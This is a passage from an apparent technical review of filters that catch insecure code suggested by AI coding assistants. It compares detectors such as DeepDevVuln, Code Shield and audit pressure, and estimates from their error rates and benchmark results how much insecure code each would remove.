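| TextZero | text-davinci-003, question only | 46.99% | 78% | 10% |
| TextFew | text-davinci-003, 6 examples | 49.01% | 75% | 9% |

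The false positive rates can be calculated from the precision and recall given in the paper. For instance, DeepDevVuln flagged 63 of the 100 vulnerable snippets. Its precision was 58.87%, so it flagged 107 snippets in total. The other 44 were false alarms, or 4.9% of the 906 snippets that weren't vulnerable.

Recall means little by itself, because a detector that flagged every snippet would have 100% recall but only 9.9% precision. CodexZero was barely more discriminating than such a detector. Its errors came largely from treating missing context as evidence of a vulnerability. For example, it reported a buffer overflow in four lines of C that write bytes to a memory location, because the snippet did not show the program reserving the memory.

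The wording of the question also mattered. When Chan and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 to identify "potential" vulnerabilities, it did about as badly as CodexZero. It did much better when they asked it to detect any security risks, which is the wording used for TextZero. TextZero and TextFew come close to DeepDevVuln overall, with higher recall and lower precision. DeepDevVuln's main advantage over them is that it is smaller.

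The test probably makes DeepDevVuln look better than it is. Random lines from ordinary files are easy to classify as secure, since many have nothing to do with security. A safe database query that looks almost like an unsafe one is a harder and more important case. Choosing the secure snippets with CodeQL also favours a model that learned from CodeQL. Of the 100 vulnerable snippets, 45 were SQL injections, so the recall figure depends heavily on one type of flaw.

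DeepDevVuln's results varied widely when Chan and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on four other existing datasets. Precision and recall were both above 95% on VulDeePecker and SeVC. On ReVeal, which draws on past vulnerabilities in Chromium and in Debian's Linux kernel, precision was 41% and recall was 61%. About 10% of ReVeal's code is vulnerable, which is a realistic share, so it is likely to be the better guide to performance on real projects.

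### From accuracy to fewer insecure suggestions

Precision and recall do not directly answer the question that matters to a developer, which is how many of the suggestions that still appear are insecure. A short calculation does. Let v be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, all as fractions. Before filtering, a share v of suggestions is insecure and 1 − v is secure. The filter misses a fraction 1 − r of the insecure ones and correctly passes a fraction 1 − f of the secure ones. The suggestions that appear therefore consist of v(1 − r) insecure and (1 − v)(1 − f) secure, and the insecure share among them is:

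```text
                               v(1 − r)
insecure share shown  =  -----------------------------
                         v(1 − r)  +  (1 − v)(1 − f)
```

In offline tests, DeepDevVuln blocked 63% of insecure suggestions (r = 0.63) and 4.9% of secure ones (f = 0.049). If 36% of suggestions are insecure, close to the share of working programs that were insecure in *SecReason*, then out of 1,000 suggestions the filter would miss 133 of the 360 insecure ones and pass 609 of the 640 secure ones. The developer would see 742 suggestions, of which 133, or 18%, would be insecure, half the share without the filter.

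The next table repeats the calculation for lower base rates. Its figures are calculated from the offline test, not measured on a working filter.

| Insecure before filtering | Insecure after filtering | Suggestions blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 36% | 18% | 26% | 88% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 11% | 59% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 5.4% | 12% |

When 1% of suggestions are insecure, a rate that may be closer to everyday coding than to a security benchmark, only about 12% of blocks are correct, so the filter withholds roughly seven or eight good suggestions for every bad one it catches. It still removes 63% of the insecure suggestions, the same share as when 36% of suggestions are insecure.

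A filter multiplies the odds that a displayed suggestion is insecure by (1 − r) / (1 − f), whatever the base rate. For DeepDevVuln, the multiplier is about 0.39. If r and f are equal, the multiplier is 1, and the filter is no better than hiding suggestions at random.

A filter can achieve a low share of insecure code and still block too much to be useful. With CodexZero as the judge, the insecure share would fall from 36% to about 8%, compared with 18% for DeepDevVuln. But CodexZero would block 91% of all suggestions, and a developer would probably switch the assistant off. Any claim about how far a filter reduces insecure code should therefore include the share of secure code it blocks.

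The calculation also assumes that r and f are the same for all kinds of code, which is very likely wrong. A base rate of 36% occurs in tasks that tend to produce flaws, where the secure answers resemble the insecure ones. DeepDevVuln's 4.9% false positive rate comes from random snippets and would probably be higher on such tasks, so 18% may well be optimistic.

### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more insecure suggestions but also blocks more secure ones. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If showing an insecure suggestion is nine times as bad as losing a secure one, it is worth blocking any suggestion with more than a 10% chance of being insecure. A bank might reasonably choose a lower threshold than someone writing a throwaway script.

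A classifier's score may not equal the chance that a suggestion is insecure. Half of DeepDevVuln's training examples were vulnerable, so its scores are at best correct when half of all code is vulnerable. Converting a score to another base rate, v, means multiplying its odds by v / (1 − v). A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes a chance of about 84% at a base rate of 36%, but only about 8% at a base rate of 1%. A threshold that is sensible for database code can therefore block far too many secure suggestions in other code.

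Chan and colleagues used early users' reactions to set the threshold for the VS Code extension, where the model flagged about 1% of snippets. They warn that false positives lead developers to ignore a tool. At the offline test's false positive rate, the model would have wrongly flagged nearly 5% of ordinary code, so either the extension used a stricter threshold or everyday snippets were less likely to be wrongly flagged. Either way, the 63% recall measured offline does not apply to the extension.

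### How detectors from 2026 compare

The closest modern counterpart to DeepDevVuln is SecCodePRM (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026), built from a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. It divides code into steps, usually at blank lines, and scores each step in light of everything before it. A sudden drop in the score marks where a flaw probably enters. The training data labels individual steps, so the model learns to locate flaws as well as detect them.

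On partial code, SecCodePRM had 45% precision and 56% recall. GPT-oss-120B, a much larger general model that the researchers only prompted, had 71% precision and 16% recall. The precision figures aren't comparable, because the published accuracy figures imply that about 6% of the code was vulnerable in SecCodePRM's test and 44% in GPT-oss-120B's. The false positive rates work out to 4% for SecCodePRM and 5% for GPT-oss-120B. The trained model, SecCodePRM, therefore found more than three times the share of flaws at nearly the same false positive rate. These results call for some caution, because the paper gives two different scores for SecCodePRM on another dataset.

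*VulnScout-C* (2026) describes a smaller classifier for C code, with 693 million parameters. It had 84.9% precision and 86.0% recall on 250 samples, and took about 5 milliseconds per sample when processing them in batches on a data-centre chip. However, 150 of the samples were vulnerable, and the results imply that it flagged 23 of the 100 secure ones. With the same error rates, its precision would be only about 29% if 10% of the samples were vulnerable.

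Larger models have not made prompting a clearly better method. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave models 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable function and its corrected version. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 71% of the vulnerable functions and 55% of the corrected ones, while GPT-5.2 flagged 93% and 84%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both functions in a pair the same verdict about 80% of the time, which suggests it was responding mainly to their shared code rather than the flaw.

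This test is much harder than Chan and colleagues' because the secure code differs from the insecure code only by the fix. It is also closer to a filter's task when a safe and an unsafe query are both plausible suggestions. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports lower false positive rates, from 15% to 46%, for six leading models on a different set of functions. The researchers were promoting their own company's detector, but the models they tested showed the same tendency to flag too much.

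A filter that asks a language model whether code is vulnerable may be inaccurate partly because it relies on the model's answer. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) instead trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read a language model's internal activations as it processed a function. The probe was right 60.0% of the time on pairs of vulnerable and corrected functions. When the researchers asked the same models for a yes-or-no verdict, accuracy was 7.4 to 8.7 points lower, close to guessing. The models' activations evidently contained some information about the flaws that their answers did not reflect.

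REVA took about a second per function, which is slow for a completion but might be acceptable for larger edits. Systems in which a model investigates the code over several calls took between two minutes and an hour and a half per function, and were no more accurate than REVA when they used the same models.

The most relevant comparison for a filter on AI-generated code is by Rahman and colleagues, who ran several detection methods on their security-tested programs, each at a false positive rate of 12%. Static analysers flagged 18% of the insecure programs, and a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 21%. An open model with 32 billion parameters, asked for a yes-or-no verdict and scored by the probability it gave to "yes", flagged 27%.

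Their own method, audit pressure, reached 32%. It gives a model the finished program and two instructions, one to review it for security and one for style. For each token, it measures how much less likely the model is to reproduce that token in the security review than in the style review. When a check is missing, the probability drops where the check should have been, so the method can detect a flaw that leaves no suspicious code.

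The table applies the filtering formula to these results, using a base rate of 36%. The last column is calculated, not measured by the researchers, and is unsuitable for ranking the detectors because the tests differ.

| Judge | Test material | Recall | False positive rate | Insecure share after filtering |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepDevVuln | Flaws from pull requests, random secure snippets | 63% | 5% | 18% |
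| SecCodePRM | Partial code | 56% | 4% | 21% |
| VulnScout-C | C samples | 86% | 23% | 9% |
| REVA | Vulnerable functions and their fixes | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | Vulnerable functions and their fixes | 71% | 55% | 27% |
| Static analysers | Working AI-generated programs | 18% | 12% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | Working AI-generated programs | 21% | 12% | 34% |
| Audit pressure | Working AI-generated programs | 32% | 12% | 30% |

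The test material seems to matter at least as much as the judge. Where secure and insecure code are easy to tell apart, a filter could cut the insecure share by half or more. On working AI-generated programs with a broad mix of flaws, the best result in the table is a drop from 36% to 30%. Many of those flaws are missing checks, and some of the security tests enforce requirements that were not in the task and that no judge could infer from the code.

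### Replacing a blocked suggestion

Hiding a suggestion leaves the developer without help, so a filter may offer a safer one instead. The simplest way is to generate several candidates and show the one with the lowest risk score. This is easier than deciding what to block, because the filter only has to rank answers to the same task and needs no threshold.

Rahman and colleagues compared ways of choosing from sets of up to six candidates that included both secure and insecure working programs. Choosing at random produced a secure program 54% of the time, choosing the one with the fewest analyser warnings 56%, and choosing by audit pressure 74%. But such mixed sets are uncommon when a model writes insecure code. For 86% of the insecure working programs, every other working attempt by the same model at the same settings was also insecure, so a filter that blocks one will usually find no secure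 working alternative.

Yu and colleagues generated 20 candidates for each task in CWEval. When they chose the candidate that the seven-billion-parameter coding model considered most probable, 33% of the choices worked and were secure. Choosing with SecCodePRM raised this to 43%. A general-purpose ranking model with no security training reached 39%, so more than half of the gain came from picking better code in general. Generating 20 candidates also takes a lot of computation for a suggestion that has to appear in half a second.

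Another approach is to warn the model about the flaw. *SecReason* applies its rules while a reasoning model is still drafting. When a rule matches, the system pauses generation, inserts a short warning that identifies the flaw and suggests a fix, and lets the model continue. A false alarm uses some extra tokens and may cause an unnecessary change, but the developer still gets an answer. The method depends on the model writing a draft before its final code, so it suits chat assistants and agents better than completion at the cursor.

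## Benchmark tests scored by static analysers

The reductions in the previous section were calculated from filters' error rates. A more direct test is to have a model write code for risky tasks, apply the filter and count the insecure code that remains. Identifying that code with a static analyser takes the least effort. Chan and colleagues ran such a test on DeepDevVuln, the small classifier they had trained to predict CodeQL's results.

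### Four models filtered by DeepDevVuln

The researchers took 29 Python scenarios from Pearce and colleagues' 2021 benchmark and added 11 in JavaScript, drawn from CodeQL's public documentation. Four models each wrote 25 completions per scenario, or 1,000 per model. One was CodeGen, an open model. The others came from OpenAI: code-cushman-001 (a small version of Codex), code-davinci-002 (the full-size version) and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

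The scoring worked like this:

1. Add each completion to its prompt and run the CodeQL query for the weakness that the scenario targets.
2. Discard completions that CodeQL cannot analyse because of syntax errors. A scenario is valid if at least one completion is left.
3. Count a valid scenario as vulnerable if CodeQL flags any of its completions.
4. Remove every completion that DeepDevVuln flags, then repeat the count on the rest.

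| Model | Vulnerable scenarios before filtering | Vulnerable scenarios after filtering | Reported reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeGen | 7 of 7 (100%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 71% |
| code-cushman-001 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 5 of 19 (26%) | 74% |
| code-davinci-002 | 24 of 26 (92%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 62% |
| text-davinci-003 | 21 of 27 (78%) | 2 of 24 (8%) | 90% |

The reported reduction is measured relative to the initial share of vulnerable code. For text-davinci-003, that share fell from 78% to 8%, a drop of 70 percentage points, or about 90% of the initial share.

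In their introduction and conclusion, Chan and colleagues quote only the 90% reduction for text-davinci-003. The average reduction across the four models is 74%. The numbers of scenarios are also small, so one more vulnerable scenario for text-davinci-003 would have cut its reduction to about 84%.

The researchers suggest that training on human feedback made text-davinci-003's code more like the human code that DeepDevVuln learned from. This is possible, but four models are too few to test it. Text-davinci-003 also had the lowest vulnerable share before filtering, so its scenarios may have contained fewer insecure completions to catch.

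### Scenarios left with nothing

The number of valid scenarios fell for three of the four models because DeepDevVuln sometimes removed every valid completion for a scenario. The next table shows what happened to all scenarios that were valid before filtering. "Clean" means CodeQL found nothing.

| Model | Valid before filtering | Only clean code left | Some vulnerable code left | No valid code left |
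|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeGen | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| code-cushman-001 | 25 | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| code-davinci-002 | 26 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 27 | 22 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 85 | 54 | 16 | 15 |

In 15 of 85 cases, a developer would have had no usable suggestion even after 25 attempts. An assistant that generates only one or two candidates would fail more often.

Leaving these cases out of the percentages does not inflate the filter's measured benefit, since counting them as valid and not vulnerable would raise the reduction from 74% to 80% for code-cushman-001 and from 62% to 71% for code-davinci-002. Removing every completion in a scenario was correct if all the valid ones were insecure, but otherwise DeepDevVuln discarded good code.

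Chan and colleagues do not report how many completions the filter removed, or how many of those were secure. This is a serious gap, because a filter can score well on their measure by blocking completions indiscriminately. Suppose 10 of the 25 completions in every scenario are vulnerable. Before filtering, every scenario counts as vulnerable. A filter that kept one random completion per scenario would cut the share of vulnerable scenarios by about 60%, to 40%, without any ability to recognise insecure code.

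DeepDevVuln is very likely much better than that, even if its false positive rate here was well above the 5% of the offline test.

In another respect the measure is strict, since a single missed completion out of 25 counts the whole scenario as vulnerable. DeepDevVuln cleared 61 of the 77 vulnerable scenarios, or 79%. To clear a scenario, it had to catch every vulnerable completion in it, so its average recall per scenario must have been at least 79%. On flaws from real pull requests, its recall was 63%. The difference is probably partly because the benchmark's scenarios are simpler than most real code, and probably also because CodeQL did the grading.

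### Training and grading with the same analyser

CodeQL provided both the labels used to train DeepDevVuln and the test of whether it worked. If CodeQL cannot detect a flaw, the filter learns to let it through and the test counts the result as clean. A filter also scores better when it blocks safe patterns that CodeQL wrongly flags.

The size of this problem depends on how much CodeQL misses. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared analysers with human reviewers on 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 Python tasks. One reviewer checked every program for the weakness its task targeted, and a second independently checked one program per task. The reviewers agreed closely and judged 39% of the programs insecure.

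| Analyser | Precision | Recall | Programs it passed as secure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeQL | 67% | 34% | 80% |
| Semgrep | 52% | 54% | 60% |

Semgrep's estimate of the share of secure programs was almost exactly the true figure of 61%, but only because its misses and false alarms happened to cancel out. A study that reported only the overall rate would have made Semgrep look very accurate.

One program that both analysers passed was meant to redirect visitors only to pages on `example.com`. It checked the address against a text pattern, but an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` could get through, and a browser would treat `evil.com` as the destination. This kind of flaw is hard for a general rule to catch because the program does have a security check, but the check is wrong.

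These figures can be used to estimate the effect of a filter that copies CodeQL's verdicts exactly. Of 1,000 such programs, 390 would be insecure. CodeQL would flag 133 of those, along with 65 secure ones. The filter would block all 198, and CodeQL would find nothing wrong with the other 802, so the measured reduction would be 100%. By the reviewers' labels, 257 of the 802 would still be insecure, so the true share of insecure programs would fall only from 39% to 32%.

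This illustration shows how inaccurate a score can be when the filter and the grader miss the same flaws. It does not correct DeepDevVuln's results, because Chan and colleagues used scenarios that each came with a CodeQL query for the relevant flaw, and CodeQL may well miss fewer flaws there.

Other comparisons suggest that CodeQL misses a lot in code written by models. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran three analysers on GPT-4o's answers to 1,140 Python tasks. CodeQL rated 99% of the answers secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 64%. In a small hand-checked sample from another model, CodeQL caught 2 of 21 vulnerable programs, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. *PurpCode* (2025) reports that CodeQL found 4 of 25 critical types of weakness in model-written code, while another analyser, CodeGuru, found 11. Some of the 25 may not have been present in the code,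 so these counts don't show how much either tool missed.

Dai and colleagues also tested PromSec, a system that uses an analyser such as Bandit to find flaws, then revises the code until the analyser finds none. If a system improves mainly by satisfying one analyser, its score from a different analyser should improve less. This happened for two models on one benchmark, where Bandit scores improved and Bearer scores declined. But for GPT-4o on the other benchmark, the Bearer score rose from 64% to 69% while the Bandit score barely changed. These results therefore do not show a consistent effect of optimising against one analyser.

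The same study shows more clearly that code can pass an analyser without working. Of DeepSeek-Coder's programs that worked but had a flaw, PromSec turned 43% into programs that passed all three analysers but no longer worked. The researchers inspected those 63 programs and found that PromSec had removed the vulnerable code in 92% of them. A test scored only by analysers would count all 63 as improvements. Chan and colleagues did not test whether their surviving completions worked, so some of the code they counted as clean may not have worked.

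Researchers still rely heavily on analysers. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine studies of AI-generated code from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static analysers, four of them without manual inspection. Some newer work interprets the scores more cautiously. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) grades programs with 41 CodeQL rules but calls the result a proxy for security. It also reports a manual inspection of 40 outputs and uses a second benchmark that adds another analyser, SonarQube.

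### Code Shield and its test set

The main benchmark for Meta's Code Shield has a similar problem, although the filter does not depend on CodeQL. Code Shield uses the Insecure Code Detector, a library that can handle incomplete code. Its 189 rules combine Semgrep patterns, regular expressions and patterns for weggli, a search tool for C and C++.

Scanning has two stages. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, the first looks for suspicious patterns within 60 milliseconds, and anything it flags goes to a more thorough stage that takes about 300 milliseconds. Around 90% of inputs need only the first stage, so most scans finish in under 70 milliseconds. Meta's *CodeShield* documentation gives a looser limit of 100 milliseconds for the first stage. Under either limit, the first stage could fit into the half-second or so available for a completion at the cursor. The second stage would often make the suggestion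 late, though the delay matters less in a chat assistant or an agent.

To create the benchmark, Meta's researchers ran the detector on open-source code and collected the places where a rule matched. For completion tasks, the ten lines before the match became the prompt. For chat tasks, a language model turned the surrounding code into a written request. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* explains that the same detector then checked the models' answers. If Code Shield blocked everything the detector flagged, the benchmark's insecure rate would fall to zero, even if the remaining code had flaws the detector missed.

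Meta's hand-labelled sample, on which the detector had 96% precision and 79% recall, is therefore much more useful. But every prompt leads up to a place where a rule once matched, so recall is probably lower in ordinary work. Lunghi and colleagues found similarly high recall, 80% to 94%, on a benchmark whose tasks were selected because analysers flag their solutions.

The detector also counts risky coding practices as insecure, whether or not an attacker could exploit them. For example, the C function `strcpy` copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available. Calling it is bad practice, but harmless if the program has already checked the length. A filter could be very accurate by this standard and still block a fair amount of code that no one could attack.

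The detector flagged 30.55% of the output from Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, on completion tasks and 38.57% on chat tasks. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* recommends Code Shield as a remedy but does not report the rate of insecure code with the filter switched on.

The precision and recall figures can be used to estimate the filter's effect on the completion tasks. Of 1,000 completions, the filter would block about 306, of which 293 would be insecure. At 79% recall, there would be about 371 insecure completions in total, so the filter would miss 78. The developer would see 694 completions, 11% of them insecure, compared with 37% without the filter. This estimate assumes that the error rates measured on earlier models also apply to Llama 3, and it is best read as covering the kinds of flaws that Code Shield's rules describe.

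There are fewer results on code that Meta did not select. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) reports running Code Shield, CodeQL and Snyk Code on C and C++ programs generated by ten models. Code Shield found three types of weakness when the models acted as ordinary coding assistants, and two when they acted as security-minded ones. The programs have no hand labels, so recall cannot be calculated, but three types is few for a tool whose rules cover about 50 across all its languages.

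Meta has since made Code Shield part of a larger set of safeguards for AI agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the full set, whose other parts check for malicious instructions hidden in the text an agent reads and for signs that the agent has departed from the user's goal. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production, so Code Shield is one of the few filters with both a published accuracy test and a confirmed deployment, although deployment does not show how much insecure code the filter stops.

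### Faster use of existing rules

Later researchers have tried to adapt analysers' rules to unfinished code without training a classifier. DeVAIC does this for Python with text patterns. *Optimizing AI-Assisted Code Generation* (2024) reports that DeVAIC is 94% accurate across 35 CWEs and takes an average of 0.14 seconds per snippet. Accuracy combines recall with the false positive rate, so this figure alone does not measure how much insecure code a filter based on DeVAIC would let through.

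*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a system that corrects code instead of withholding it. A diffusion language model starts with a program full of gaps and fills them in over several passes, so it can go back and change earlier choices. The researchers reused rules from CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit and added a layer that applies them to programs with gaps. When a rule matches, this layer identifies the tokens responsible, and the model rewrites them. The researchers also tried the three original analysers in the same role, using a seven-billion-parameter model:

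| Analyser | Secure programs | Programs both secure and working | Extra time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 54.7% | 14.7% | – |
| Bandit | 62.7% | 17.3% | 36% |
| Semgrep | 62.7% | 17.3% | 288% |
| CodeQL | 54.7% | 14.7% | Timed out |
| Adapted rules | 80.7% | 24.7% | 6.1% |

The adapted version used no new hand-written rules, so its advantage seems to come from applying existing rules to incomplete code. But 56% of the programs were secure but did not work, which makes the rise to 80.7% much less impressive.

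CodeQL was too slow to use during generation, whereas DeepDevVuln takes milliseconds and still removed most of what CodeQL would have flagged. A fast filter can therefore reproduce much of a static analyser's results on model-written code. How much this helps developers depends on how accurate those results are.

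## Benchmark tests scored by exploits and security tests

Static analysers miss many flaws, so the most dependable way to judge a filter is to run the code it lets through. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Only programs that pass functional tests go on to a security test, which is usually an actual attack. For flaws that are hard to test this way, several language models judge the code by majority vote.

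Both checks have to cover the same program. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a program that returns a constant or leaves out the requested operation may withstand every attack, despite being useless, because it never reaches the vulnerable step.

A program can survive the attacks and still be insecure. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) therefore treats exploit results as an upper bound on security. Livshits (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that automated attackers often miss a flaw because they never reach it.

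### Three benchmarks with different kinds of alert

Lunghi and colleagues published the most useful test of this kind in November 2026. They studied how well static analysers detect insecure code, and whether telling a model about an alert leads it to write better code. Three open-weight models wrote the programs: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the newer, larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The researchers ran two analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, on each program and counted it as flagged if either raised an alert.

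The researchers expected the results to depend on how well the alerts matched real flaws, so they picked three Python benchmarks that differ in this respect. Each benchmark has its own method of checking whether code is secure, separate from the two analysers.

SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with functional and security tests. Many of its weaknesses have no recognisable pattern in the code, so analysers rarely flag them.

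*BaxBench* (2025) introduced a set of web application backends, the parts that run on a server. Security experts wrote exploits for each backend, and the benchmark runs these exploits against the live application as a malicious user would. Lunghi and colleagues used the 84 Python tasks that need only one file. The most common alert on the programs written for these tasks is for something the task requires.

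RiskyPy is the benchmark most favourable to analysers. To build it, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (*RiskyPy*, 2026) had a language model write tasks that combine up to three of 12 risky areas of programming, such as database access and shell commands. They kept a task only if a small model could solve it and if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution. The published set has 101 tasks, and the November study used 73.

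RiskyPy has no security tests. Scoring it with Bandit and Semgrep would have been circular, so Lunghi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge whether each program had an exploitable flaw. To check its judgments, two experienced engineers labelled 50 programs by hand. They agreed on only 33, mostly because one was much stricter. GPT-5.1 gave the same label on 28 of those 33, and its labels matched each engineer's more often than the engineers' labels matched each other. GPT-5.1's judgment is therefore about as reliable as one expert's, and less reliable than a successful exploit.

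### What the analysers flagged

The next table covers only programs that worked. It leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on BaxBench, where the model produced just 12 working applications.

| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0–87.3% | 4.2–5.6% | 75.0–83.3% |
| BaxBench | 41.0–61.2% | 32.4–41.5% | 38.6–68.0% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5–58.0% | 80.0–93.8% | 47.6–61.2% |

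On SecEvalPlus, the analysers missed more than 94% of the insecure programs. For the two Qwen models, flagged programs were insecure less often (80.0% and 83.3%) than working programs overall (81.1% and 87.3%).

The high insecure rates on SecEvalPlus may partly reflect tests that enforce unstated requirements, as Rahman and colleagues found in other benchmarks.

RiskyPy's high recall is also less impressive than it looks, because the analysers flagged between 75.5% and 89.6% of all working programs.

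The most discouraging result came from BaxBench. Among the working applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote, 38.6% of those flagged were exploitable, compared with 41.0% overall. An alert therefore did not help predict whether an attack would succeed.

### What blocking the flagged programs would do

Lunghi and colleagues report enough detail to calculate what a filter that withholds flagged code would have done, though they did not test one. The calculation below uses DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, and pools its three runs on each benchmark.

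| Benchmark | Insecure before blocking | Programs blocked | Insecure after blocking | Secure programs lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SecEvalPlus | 215 of 347 (62.0%) | 12 | 206 of 335 (61.5%) | 3 of 132 |
| BaxBench | 68 of 166 (41.0%) | 57 | 46 of 109 (42.2%) | 35 of 98 |
| RiskyPy | 96 of 211 (45.5%) | 189 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 99 of 115 |

The filter would do almost nothing on SecEvalPlus. On BaxBench it would withhold about a third of the working applications and leave the insecure share very slightly higher. The insecure share would fall substantially only on RiskyPy, where the filter would also block 86% of the secure programs, which few developers would accept.

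Switching off one rule would keep most of the 35 secure applications lost on BaxBench, but the filter would then block very little, because no other rule interrupted DeepSeek-V4.1-flash more than eight times on that benchmark.

The same calculation for Qwen2.5-72B gives similar results. The insecure share would stay at 81% on SecEvalPlus and fall from 61% to 57% on BaxBench. On RiskyPy it would fall from 58% to 48%, but the filter would block 139 of 181 working programs.

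Filters did somewhat better in *SecReason*. On its 888 working programs, written by six newer models in five programming languages, Semgrep's official rules had a precision of 59.8% and the 36.7% recall mentioned earlier. Blocking every flagged program would remove about 119 insecure programs and 80 secure ones, or one in seven of the secure programs. The insecure share would fall modestly, from 36.5% to about 30%.

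These calculations apply to analysers that mostly match patterns. CodeQL traces how data moves through a program and might do better, but Lunghi and colleagues left it out because it is too slow to run after every line. Their study also covers only Python, and both studies tested whole programs instead of the few lines an assistant typically suggests at the cursor.

It is hard to say whether short completions would be easier to filter, because they have less room for several flaws but also provide less context.

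### Language models as the filter

In the comparison by Rahman and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 21% of the insecure programs, barely more than the static analysers' 18%. The comparison covered 3,506 working programs from six models and is the best test of whether a language model can catch the missing checks that analysers overlook. A language model might catch them because it can consider what a program ought to contain.

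Combining audit pressure, the researchers' own measure, with the analysers slightly raised the share of insecure code flagged, from 32% to 37%, at the same false positive rate of 12%. A filter with the combined method's error rates would cut an insecure share of 36% to about 29%, close to the estimate for Semgrep on *SecReason*'s programs.

GPT-5.6 Sol was more useful when it only had to compare programs. From sets that included both secure and insecure working programs, it picked a secure one 68% of the time, compared with 53% for a random choice and 77% for audit pressure. The difference between 68% and 77% could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol was also good at finding the flaw, ranking the vulnerable statement first in 70% of the insecure programs, compared with 54% for audit pressure.

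Audit pressure needs no paid service, but with a 32-billion-parameter model it takes one to two seconds per program on a single consumer graphics card, which is too slow for completing code as the programmer types. A much smaller judge model may be possible. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for the purpose, clearly outperformed two static tools on 142 human-labelled Python samples. The sample is small, and human labels are a less reliable test than exploits.

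Another option is to run a language model on code that static analysers pass. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) collected 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, and 654 of them produced no alert from Bandit or Semgrep. GPT-5.4-nano flagged 394 possible weaknesses in 235 of those 654 files. A second agent, using the same model, then wrote and ran exploits for each one, and the researchers counted a weakness as confirmed if at least three of five attempts succeeded.

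The agent confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, which were 12.7% of the files that had passed both analysers. Some were of kinds that neither analyser reported anywhere in the collection, such as predictable random numbers and password hashes that can be computed too quickly.

This rate is a poor estimate for ordinary AI-generated code because one dataset of deliberately risky programs supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. In the dataset closest to normal programming tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses. Using one model for both stages also increases the chance that both make the same mistakes. Still, the first stage resembles a filter, and 83 of the 235 files it would have blocked had a confirmed flaw. The true precision could be higher, since a failed exploit does not show that the code is safe.

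### Returning the finding to the model

An assistant can give the model the analyser's findings and have it try again, instead of withholding the flagged code. Lunghi and colleagues designed two ways to do this as the model writes, both using Semgrep to check the program line by line.

The first method, Comment, prompts the model to describe each block of code in a short comment before writing it. When Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes everything after the last such comment and adds a new one stating that the code will avoid the problem. The model continues from there.

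Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert and a recommended fix to the end of the user's message, with a note that the task's requirements take priority over the recommendation. It adds no extra comments to the code. If the same alert comes back, the model starts writing the program again from the beginning.

The researchers compared these with three existing methods that rewrite finished programs. FDSP gives the model Bandit's report and tries several repairs. PromSec, described in the previous section, revises code until Bandit reports no problems. Self-Refine asks the model to criticise and improve its own work without an analyser.

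The next table compares Steering with the hypothetical blocking filter for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The percentages are shares of all requests, including those where the model's code did not work. The figures for blocking are calculated.

| Benchmark | Result | No intervention | Blocking | Steering |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RiskyPy | Working and secure | 52.5% | 7.3% | 64.4% |
| RiskyPy | Working but insecure | 43.8% | 2.7% | 17.8% |
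| BaxBench | Working and secure | 38.9% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| BaxBench | Working but insecure | 27.0% | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| SecEvalPlus | Working and secure | 31.4% | 30.7% | 34.8% |
| SecEvalPlus | Working but insecure | 51.2% | 49.0% | 46.9% |

Blocking can never increase the amount of secure working code, because it only removes suggestions. Steering did increase it on RiskyPy, where it also removed more than half of the insecure programs. The gain on SecEvalPlus was too small to rule out chance, and on BaxBench, Steering made results significantly worse.

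Even on RiskyPy, the analyser accounts for only part of the gain. Self-Refine reached 63.5% without any alerts, and FDSP reached 66.2%. Steering's advantage was that it used fewer tokens, 1.7 times the usual amount compared with 9.8 times for FDSP and 18.3 times for Self-Refine. But running Semgrep after every line and restarting the model raised the average time per program from 2 seconds to about 19.

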